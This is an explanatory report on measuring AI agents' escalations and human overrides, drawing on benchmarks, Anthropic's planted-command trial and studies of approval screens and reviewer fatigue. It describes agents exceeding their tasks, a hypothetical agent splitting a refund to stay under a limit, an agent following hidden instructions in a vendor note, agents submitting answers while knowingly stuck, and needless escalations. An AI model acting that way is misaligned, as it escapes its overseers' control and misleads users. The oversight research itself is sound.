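| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
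| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

On the database tasks, the two GPT models asked reasonably well-targeted questions but missed more than three quarters of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro found far more gaps, but its questions were less well targeted.

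Most gaps became visible only once the agent had started work. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of each database task, without access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Some failures occurred even after Claude recognised a gap. In 45% of the Claude failures that a model-based judge classed as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

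A higher Ask-F1, which weighs precision and recall equally, doesn't always mean a higher pass rate. On software tasks, GPT-5.4 has a higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 1.3% of the tasks, compared with Claude's 9.4%. The tasks are designed to require an agent to resolve every gap, so missing one means failing the task, while needless questions don't lower the pass rate. An operator for whom a missed escalation is much worse than a needless one should look at precision and recall separately.

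Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. Both precision and recall improved on held-out tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The held-out sets had only 30 tasks each, but the result suggests that asking good questions is partly a general skill that developers can train.

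The benchmark has limits as a measure of whether escalations follow a policy. Every task contains gaps that call for at least one question, so the benchmark can't be used to calculate a needless-escalation rate per task. A sensible question also counts as irrelevant if it concerns something that isn't on the list of gaps. More importantly, the gaps concern missing information, not limits on the agent's authority. An agent could score well by finding out exactly how much a customer is owed, and still pay a 620-dollar refund without approval.

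### The tau-bench family

The tau-bench (τ-bench) benchmarks are closer to the airline's situation. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the original in June 2024, τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer, has to follow a written policy and can use tools to look up or change records. The airline agent's tools include one that transfers the customer to a human, and *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the full set.

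Later versions of the benchmark are harder. *τ²-Bench* added telecom support tasks in which the customer also has to take actions, such as changing a phone setting, and the best assistants solved only 34% to 49% of them at publication. The current version has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's dataset registry entry *sierra-research/tau3-bench*. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes a new banking domain and a test of voice agents. Voice agents make some needless requests that have nothing to do with policy, such as asking again when background noise drowns out the customer's "yes" to a cancellation.

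*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking part. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents before it acts, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. The best configuration, with GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks. When the researchers supplied exactly the documents each task needed, the best score was 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. These were the scores at release, and newer models may score higher.

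In some of the failures, the agent should have asked or checked. Shi and colleagues attribute about 23% of the failures to inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards. Another 4% came from trusting the customer too much. In one case, a customer claimed that the bank had approved all his disputes, and the agent applied the credits while a dispute was still under review.

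The τ²-bench score doesn't measure escalation. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes each task in the benchmark's airline, retail and telecom domains as requiring the agent either to refuse or to act correctly. To pass, the agent has to leave the database in the right final state and satisfy a set of written statements about the conversation. Transferring a customer to a human doesn't change any booking. When the right final state is an unchanged database, refusing the request and transferring the customer therefore leave the database in the same state, and the score can distinguish them only through the written statements. To calculate escalation recall, a researcher would have to label which tasks require a transfer and then check the log for one.

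The total also doesn't show why tasks failed. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) sorted 11 telecom runs that GPT-5-mini failed by cause and found one in which the agent had transferred the customer instead of troubleshooting. One author did the sorting without a second annotator, so this is an example of a needless escalation and not an estimate of how common they are.

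#### Errors in the answer keys

A benchmark's known answers are useful only if they are correct. Princeton HAL, a university project that runs public agent benchmarks, warns on its *Benchmark* page for the original airline set that 24 of the set's 50 tasks have known problems in grading or specification. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy barred it from cancelling, or to issue compensation certificates when the required conditions weren't met, so agents failed these tasks if they followed the policy and could pass if they broke it. Princeton HAL also offers a cleaned set of the remaining 26 tasks, and Sierra says that τ³-bench includes fixes from Amazon, Anthropic and other outside contributors.

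Even a correct answer key checks only the result, not how the agent reached it. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reran the original airline and retail tasks with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and had a model-based judge look for violations in the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. The judge found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of these runs, depending on the model and domain. If runs with violations no longer count as successes, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks falls from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's on airline tasks falls from 40% to 9%.

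The judge behind these figures looked for misstated rules, invented data and unanswered questions as well as unauthorised actions. The researchers checked all 131 tainted airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, but breaches of policy in the agent's actions made up only 24% to 35% of the errors, depending on the model. They also found tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer. In some, the alternative satisfied the written statements but failed the database check. Occasionally the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the action never ran and the agent passed by accident.

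The simulated customer is less of a problem in the newer banking domain. Shi and colleagues had two annotators read 194 conversations, and the annotators found only four in which the customer made an error that could have prevented a correct agent from succeeding. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks also checked every expected answer. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated customers still vary less than real ones in expertise, dialect and grammar.

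### A bank's triage agent

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built by NatWest, a British bank, that asks customers about a suspicious or disputed payment and sorts the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive. A second component checks whether the conversation should leave the automated chat, for example because the customer wants to stop or shows signs of vulnerability, and if so directs the customer to another channel, such as a specialist phone line. The bank reported that in testing, precision and recall for these handoffs each exceeded 90% in all the key scenarios.

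The test used a set of trigger phrases. Atreya and colleagues don't report the number of phrases, the exact scores, or the share of test conversations that required a handoff. A larger test measured how well the agent classified cases, but not how well it handed them over. It used around 3,000 synthetic customers, each built from the transcript of a real phone call and the details of the transaction.

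Synthetic scenarios can show whether an agent recognises the situations its designers thought of. A bank can use them to test rare and serious cases without putting a customer at risk, and rerun them after every change to the software. A fall in recall from 95% to 80% on the same scenarios would be a good reason to delay a release. But the scenarios can't show how the agent responds to signs that nobody wrote into them. For example, a frightened customer may use no recognisable phrase and simply give shorter and shorter answers.

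Precision is especially hard to carry over from a test to live use because it depends on how common the required cases are. Suppose half of a 1,000-conversation test requires a handoff, and the agent catches 90% of those cases and wrongly hands over 10% of the rest. It makes 450 required handoffs and 50 needless ones, for a precision of 90%. If only 20 of 1,000 live conversations require a handoff, the same agent makes 18 required handoffs and 98 needless ones. Its recall is still 90%, but its precision falls to about 16%. NatWest's test may have had a realistic mix of cases, but a reader can't tell without the numbers.

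Human judgement is also a weak standard for some of these cases. When the bank's experts and a model-based judge rated the same conversations, they agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% on empathy and frustration. Recognising a vulnerable customer is probably more like judging empathy or frustration.

### What an escalation rate shows without labels

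To count missed escalations in live use, an operator has to audit cases that nobody reviewed. The escalation rate alone is still informative in a few situations.

A sudden change in the escalation rate is a reason to investigate. If the airline's rate drops from 10% to 4% on the day of a software update, the airline should find out why before it relies on the agent's refunds. The drop may be harmless, but in a month with thousands of cases, it is unlikely to be chance.

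A comparison between groups can reveal errors too. Suppose the airline handles 500 refund requests in English and 500 in Spanish, with the same mix of amounts and fares, and the agent escalates 50 of the English requests and 80 of the Spanish ones. The policy doesn't mention language, so it requires the same number of escalations in both groups. The agent must therefore be escalating too many Spanish requests, too few English ones, or both, but the rates alone don't show which.

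The escalation rate supports the firmest conclusions when the operator knows how many cases require escalation. If 100 of 1,000 customers ask for refunds above the limit and the agent escalates only 60 cases, it has missed at least 40, so its recall is at most 60%. A rate at or above the required share shows much less, since agent B escalates exactly the right number of cases but misses 70 of those that require it. The airline should calculate the required share from what customers request, not what the agent pays, because an agent can split a 620-dollar refund into two 310-dollar payments that are both under the limit.

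## What a human override says about the agent

In the earlier hypothetical log, reviewers refused 12 of 400 approval prompts, or 3%. A formula shows how that rate depends on both the agent and its reviewers.

Let *b* be the share of bad actions among those that reviewers see, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the false override rate, which is the share of acceptable actions that reviewers stop. The override rate *O* is then

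$$O = b\,d + (1-b)\,f$$

The term *bd* covers bad actions that reviewers stopped, and (1 − *b*)*f* covers acceptable ones that they stopped by mistake. Suppose 20 of the 400 actions were bad, so *b* is 5%. If reviewers stopped 10 of those 20 and 2 of the 380 acceptable actions, they stopped 12 in all. They would also have stopped 12 if only 12 actions were bad and they caught every one and stopped nothing else, or if no action was bad and all 12 stops were mistakes. The override rate is 3% in each case, so you can't infer *b* from the override rate alone.

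Someone who knows *d* and *f* can solve for *b*:

$$b = \frac{O-f}{d-f}$$

The formula fails if *d* equals *f*, because reviewers then refuse good and bad actions equally often, and the override rate stays the same whatever the agent does. If it gives a share below 0% or above 100%, the values of *d* and *f* don't describe the reviewers who produced *O*.

The formula also shows that the override rate can change very little when an agent gets worse. Suppose reviewers stop 15% of bad actions and 1% of acceptable ones. If the share of bad actions doubles from 5% to 10%, the override rate rises only from 1.7% to 2.4%. On 400 prompts, that is about 7 refusals in one month and 10 in the next, a difference that chance could easily produce. If reviewers stopped 90% of bad actions instead, refusals would rise from about 22 to 40, an increase that somebody would probably notice.

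### Planted commands in Claude Code

An operator can measure the detection rate with planted test cases, which are known bad actions shown to reviewers who don't expect them. Anthropic reported a trial of this kind in August 2026. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

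Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that it let through. These figures imply that the classifier and the testers both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

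The 13.6% is an average over whole sessions, and the testers did worse as prompts accumulated. Anthropic also gives no false override rate for them. A tester who refused one prompt in seven without reading any of them would also stop about 14% of dangerous commands. Probably few testers did this, but without that rate the trial shows only how often they refused the planted command, not how well they distinguished it from other commands.

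According to the same announcement, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in normal use, an override rate of 3%. In an earlier post about auto mode, Anthropic put approvals at 93%, an override rate of 7%. If the two figures measure the same thing, the override rate has more than halved. The agent may have improved, users may have grown less attentive, or the mix of prompts may have changed.

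Users change which permission prompts they see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or used a mode that skips permission checks. Clicking "don't ask again" removes prompts that users would mostly have approved, so they refuse a larger share of the prompts that remain.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval before starting work. Anthropic takes the contrast with permission prompts as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The higher rate shows that users don't approve everything, but it doesn't establish that they are thirteen times as attentive to plans. Users lose little by rejecting a plan, and may do it just because they prefer another approach. The two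 override rates also concern different kinds of error, since a "bad" plan is one the user doesn't want, while a bad command in the trial was one that could do damage.

A survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, gives some support to the idea that people check an agent's actions less closely than its other output. It covered 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who knew of none. The sample isn't representative, and people may misjudge their own habits. But a developer could plausibly read every line of new code and still approve the command that installs it without a close look, since a command's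 effects may never appear in the code.

#### How far the 13.6% carries over

A tester who approved a destructive command in the trial risked nothing, because the project belonged to someone else and existed only for the study. A developer asked to approve a command on her own production database has a strong reason to read it. But she may also have approved thousands of harmless prompts over the past year and be in a hurry, so it isn't clear which way the artificial setting biased the result.

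Anthropic also has an interest in this result. It published the trial to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and a low detection rate for people makes that decision look better. In an earlier, more cautious post, Anthropic reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, and called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. The two posts are compatible because the trial measured ordinary testers, not careful reviewers. In the August announcement, Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

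### An assistant that goes beyond its task

People in another experiment from the same month did much better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of giving an agent permission. Yan preregistered the study, fixing the outcomes and main analyses before collecting data. The 113 participants all worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, including clearing an inbox and getting to an airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond them, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

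One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 saw only the ten actions that a language model had escalated, which included all seven overreaching ones. The remaining 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

In Yan's study, the people who answered every prompt approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%) and refused the other 59.7%. They approved 94.1% of the required actions, so their false override rate was 5.9%. With 7 bad actions in 18, *b* is 38.9%, and the formula gives an override rate of 0.389 × 0.597 + 0.611 × 0.059, or about 27%. About 22 of this group's 164 refusals stopped actions the task required.

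The 60% conceals large differences between actions:

| Overreaching action | Refusals by people who saw every prompt |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 4 of 34 (12%) |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 22 of 34 (65%) |
| Delete an old work timesheet permanently | 22 of 34 (65%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 22 of 34 (65%) |
| Read private messages | 22 of 34 (65%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 23 of 34 (68%) |
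| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 27 of 34 (79%) |

Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, even if the participant welcomed it. Some of the approvals were therefore from people accepting extra help, such as a phone call to the airport, which few would object to, rather than from people missing a danger. This makes the 60% hard to compare with Anthropic's 13.6%, which concerned commands that nobody should have approved. The table also shows that a reviewer's detection rate depends on the type of action. The same 34 people would produce very different values of *d* for an agent that mostly makes helpful-looking phone calls than for one that mostly posts in public.

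#### Why written rules gave less protection

Yan mainly tested whether setting rules in advance protects people better, and found that it did not. The rule-writing group blocked 97 of 245 overreaching actions, or about 40%. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with a model screening the actions, but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

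Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to decide those cases when prompted during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about (67%), while only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where every action in the script was overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Rule-writers saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but Yan found no reliable reduction in total time once rule-setting was included. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a user's confidence in a permission system is poor evidence that it protects them.

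The comparison is useful because every group supervised the same script. People who answered every prompt refused 60% of the overreaching actions put to them, and rule-writers refused 33%. Someone who saw only those refusal rates might conclude that the rule-writers had a better-behaved assistant. The prompts did differ in one respect, since a rule-writer saw an action only if her own rule was "ask". But the rule-writers also approved each of the seven actions at a higher rate.

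The simulated day involved no real money or messages, and participants finished it in about 11 minutes on average. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the rule-writing group to even out the numbers, so assignment was not fully random.

### What a 3% override rate is compatible with

The same override rate implies a very different share of bad actions, *b*, depending on whether the detection rate is 13.6% or 60%. The table shows *b* when reviewers refuse 3% of prompts.

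| False override rate | *b* if reviewers stop 13.6% of bad actions | *b* if reviewers stop 60% of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 5% |
| 1% | 16% | 3.4% |
| 2% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% |

If 22% of the airline's 400 prompts were for bad actions, reviewers stopped 12 of about 88 bad actions and approved the other 76. If 5% were, they stopped 12 of 20 and approved 8. If the false override rate was 3%, the agent proposed nothing bad and all 12 refusals were mistakes.

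The table illustrates a range and doesn't estimate the error rate of Claude Code or any other product. One of its detection rates comes from testers on an artificial project, and the other comes from non-programmers judging whether an assistant had exceeded its task. Nobody has shown that either rate applies to developers at work. Yan's false override rate of 5.9% doesn't fit Claude Code users, who refuse only 3% of all prompts. Using that rate in the formula with the 60% detection rate gives a negative share of bad actions.

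Even a low rate of false overrides can make a classifier appear to be preventing harm. In its August announcement, Anthropic says the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of recent sessions at Gusto, a customer, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has a chance of 1 − 0.996<sup>26</sup>, or about 10%, of including at least one false block. Gusto's blocks may well have been justified, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since that test, but the same 10% could appear even if no agent at Gusto had tried anything dangerous.

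### The approval screen

A reviewer can judge only what the approval prompt shows. Suppose a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into a report. It then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request breaks the user's instruction only because of the raw rows the agent added to the report several steps earlier.

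*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens using this scenario and others like it. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, six harmless and six that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

The conventional screen showed a short description of the action. Another version added the exact details of the call, such as the file and the recipient. A fuller one also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The researchers' design, called a Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the outcome. It quoted the user's restriction, stated in one place what the action would do given the earlier steps,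 and linked that statement to the events behind it. It didn't state whether the action broke the rules.

The table gives the detection and false override rates, together with the override rate that follows from the counts.

| Screen | Bad actions stopped (*d*) | Acceptable actions stopped (*f*) | Override rate (*O*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 26.7% |
| With exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 33.3% |
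| With instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 45.0% |

Half of the actions were bad on every screen, so *b* never changed, but the override rate rose from 27% to 45%. An operator who introduced the ledger and watched only the override rate would think that the agent had become much worse. Applying the formula with the short description's values of *d* (45.0%) and *f* (8.3%) would also mislead the operator, because an override rate of 45% would then give a *b* of 100%, implying that every proposed action was bad when half were fine.

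The extra information slowed decisions, from a median of 16.3 seconds with the short description to 38.6 with the log and 33.2 with the ledger. The share of harmless actions that reviewers approved also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the gain in detection came from showing the instructions and history at all. The ledger's further advantage over the log was 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points in the ledger's favor to 3.8 points against it. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, Hossain and colleagues found no difference between the log and the ledger, with reviewers approving 7 of 30 with each.

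The study was exploratory, its groups were small, and half the requests were malicious, a far higher share than reviewers see at work. A reviewer who expects trouble half the time probably reads more closely than one who has seen nothing wrong for weeks, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to a real workplace. But the difference between screens was large enough that an operator should measure *d* and *f* again after redesigning the prompt.

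### Interruptions and experience

People's habits also change, even when the prompt stays the same. As Claude Code users gain experience, they interrupt the agent more often (about 9% of turns, up from 5%) but also switch off approval prompts more often. Refusing a command at a prompt doesn't count as an interruption, but once the prompts are off, users can only stop that command by interrupting.

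Suppose a newcomer refuses 6 prompts and interrupts 5 turns in 100 turns. She then turns on automatic approval and objects to the same 11 things over the next 100 turns. Her interruption rate rises from 5% to 11%, even though her standards and the agent's work haven't changed. To compare the two periods, an operator has to add refusals and interruptions together. Anthropic also cautions that Claude Code's default settings pushed new users towards approving actions one by one. Part of the shift therefore reflects the product's design rather than what people learned from using it.

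Among the company's own staff, by contrast, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A falling override rate is easier to interpret alongside a measure of results. Interventions would also have fallen if staff had stopped paying attention, but that would not explain why the success rate doubled. An improvement in the agent explains both changes more naturally.

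The evidence for that is still indirect. Claude sorted the sessions by difficulty and judged whether each had succeeded, so a mistake that both the user and Claude missed could count as a success. The doubled success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average per session. Models, software and working habits may all have changed over that period. Anthropic describes the result as users granting more autonomy and getting better outcomes, which fits the data but doesn't show how much of the change came from the agent.

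Escalation and override rates both depend on how hard the work is. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 sessions, people interrupted Claude more often as tasks became more complex, and Claude's requests for clarification increased even faster. A team that moves on to harder projects should therefore expect both rates to rise even if the agent hasn't changed. Anthropic adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

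Complex work can also leave people fewer chances to override the agent. Among customers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classification sometimes identified a human where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical as a task gets longer. An agent may therefore get fewer overrides on its hardest work because people are less involved, not because it makes fewer mistakes.

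### When the override is the mistake

An organisation that treats every override as an agent error assumes that the reviewer was right. In the terms of the formula, the share of overrides that were right is

$$\frac{b\,d}{O}$$

In the approval-screen experiment, this share is about 84% for the ledger. Like escalation precision, it falls when bad cases are rare. If one action in 100 had been bad and reviewers had kept the same *d* and *f*, only about 5% of their refusals would have been right. But real reviewers would probably refuse less often if they saw so few bad actions.

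Researchers have studied this problem for longer with risk scores, which are computer predictions that staff are free to disagree with. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones need further investigation. A tool gave each call a risk score, but for a time a glitch made it display some scores wrongly. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They did not know about the glitch, so their decisions must have been based partly on their own judgement of the case.

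Their overrides were therefore informative about the tool's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests this was because the workers could look up the information behind the score, had time to do so, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone approving an agent's shell commands in the middle of other work may have none of these advantages.

Overrides by judges turned out much worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in which an algorithm recommended releasing or detaining a defendant before trial and the judge could overrule it. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved if released, so they used statistical methods designed for this missing data. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most made overrides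 that were no better than random.

*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones. The evidence suggests that, for most judges, the overrides were the larger source of error. Treating every override as an algorithm error would therefore be misleading, because it would imply that the algorithm was wrong about more than half of the high-risk defendants.

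People are sometimes right to override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Extra information alone doesn't explain who does well, because the judges in general, like the child-welfare workers, could see things the score left out, including details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health. The kind of error may partly explain the difference between the two studies. A score corrupted by a glitch can clash obviously with the facts of a case, whereas a judge has little against which to check a sound prediction about a stranger's behavior over the coming months.

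Reviewers also override for reasons unrelated to the case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much less likely to override recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their override rate returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

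Concern about blame may explain part of this. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a period in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that judges worry less about making a mistake when they can point to the algorithm if a released defendant reoffends.

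The same incentive could affect people who supervise agents. An airline supervisor who expects to be held personally responsible for every bad refund has more reason to refuse doubtful ones than a supervisor who can say that the agent recommended them. A change in how the airline assigns responsibility could therefore quickly change its override rate.

The airline can at least find out which of its overrides were right. Twelve refusals are few enough for a second supervisor to review without knowing what the first one decided, with some approved cases mixed in so that she doesn't expect every file to be a refusal. She has to judge each file on its merits because, as with the detained defendant, a refund that was never issued leaves no outcome to check. If she agrees with 9 of the 12 refusals and her judgement is sound, the agent proposed at least 9 bad actions in 400 prompts, or 2.25%, and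 the first reviewer was wrong to refuse the other 3. Any other bad actions would be among the 388 that the reviewers approved.

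## How the number of requests changes the reviewer

The override formula treats the detection rate *d* as fixed, but a reviewer may catch a smaller share of harmful actions as the agent makes more requests. In the trial with 1,053 testers, Anthropic found that people stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose 5% of the actions that the airline's agent puts to a supervisor are bad, and she wrongly refuses 1% of the acceptable ones. If the share of bad actions she detects falls from 17% to 5%, her override rate falls by a third, from 1.8% to 1.2%, even though the agent hasn't changed. The share of bad actions she approves rises from 83% to 95%.

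A manager who takes the lower override rate as a sign of a better agent may give the agent more work. The agent then sends more prompts, the supervisor has less attention for each one, and the override rate falls again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the underlying problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

Fatigue may not explain the whole drop from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor decided when to show the planted command. If testers who click quickly were more likely to see it late in a session, part of the drop reflects differences between testers.

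### The cost rule with a fallible reviewer

The original cost threshold assumed a reviewer who catches every error. If she catches only a share *d*, escalating a case costs the review plus the errors she misses:

$$c_l + (1-p)(1-d)\,c_w$$

Acting alone still costs (1 − *p*)*c<sub>w</sub>*, so escalation is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,d\,c_w > c_l$$

If an action has a 10% chance of being wrong and the reviewer catches every error, escalation is worthwhile when an error costs more than 10 times as much as a review. If the reviewer catches 17% of errors, the error has to cost about 59 times as much, and at 5% it has to cost 200 times as much. If a review costs the airline $5, these thresholds are $50, $294 and $1,000.

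This calculation ignores false overrides. If the supervisor refuses 5% of correct refunds, and each refusal costs the airline $20 in complaints, escalation adds an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.05 × $20, or $0.90. At 17% detection, the error would have to cost about $347 for escalation to break even.

The rule also treats each review separately, although one review can make the next one worse. Suppose the agent escalates 40 actions, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and the supervisor detects 17% of errors. On average, 4 of the actions are wrong and she stops 0.68 of them. The airline then adds 160 routine actions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. This raises the average number of wrong actions to 5.6, but if her detection rate falls to 5% across all 200 actions, she stops only 0.28. She would have to keep the rate above about 12% to stop more wrong actions than before.

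### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and deliberately included many hard cases, such as installing a software package or deleting a folder that only looks important. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer.

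The labels themselves are open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one focused on compliance. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa compares the observed agreement *P<sub>o</sub>* with the agreement *P<sub>e</sub>* that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

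A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If chance produced 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 would correspond to observed agreement of about 71%. The pragmatic role labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious role labelled only 45 safe. Since one model played all three roles, the difference shows how much the label depends on tolerance for risk. Human reviewers might disagree more or less than these roles did.

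The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first *C* reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, for example, the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th review. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that ran automatically or that the reviewer approved.

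| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, escalating everything was worse than escalating 64% to 72% of actions. But Turan assumed the shape of the reviewer's fatigue curve, which nobody has measured, and says the optimum follows from that assumption. A simulated reviewer who never tired would do best by seeing every action.

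The percentages are not targets for a real deployment either. Two thirds of Turan's actions needed approval or blocking, but most commands in an ordinary session are routine, so the best rate would probably be much lower. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas the testers in Anthropic's trial missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

### Prescribing alerts in hospitals

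Research on real people handling a heavy load of requests goes back much further in hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software may interrupt with an alert about an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unusual dose. The doctor can accept the alert and change the order, or override the alert and go ahead.

"Override" has the opposite meaning for clinical alerts. A clinician who overrides an alert dismisses a warning, which corresponds to approving an agent's action, while accepting the alert corresponds to refusing the action. If clinicians override 95% of alerts, the equivalent for an agent is a 95% approval rate, or an override rate of 5%. Calling the clinician's response a "dismissal" avoids the confusion. The comparison is imperfect because an alert is a warning that something may be wrong, while most approval prompts are only requests for permission.

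Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians dismissed between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so a high dismissal rate isn't necessarily a problem. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors checked dismissals against guidelines and patient records, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the dismissals appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for drug allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

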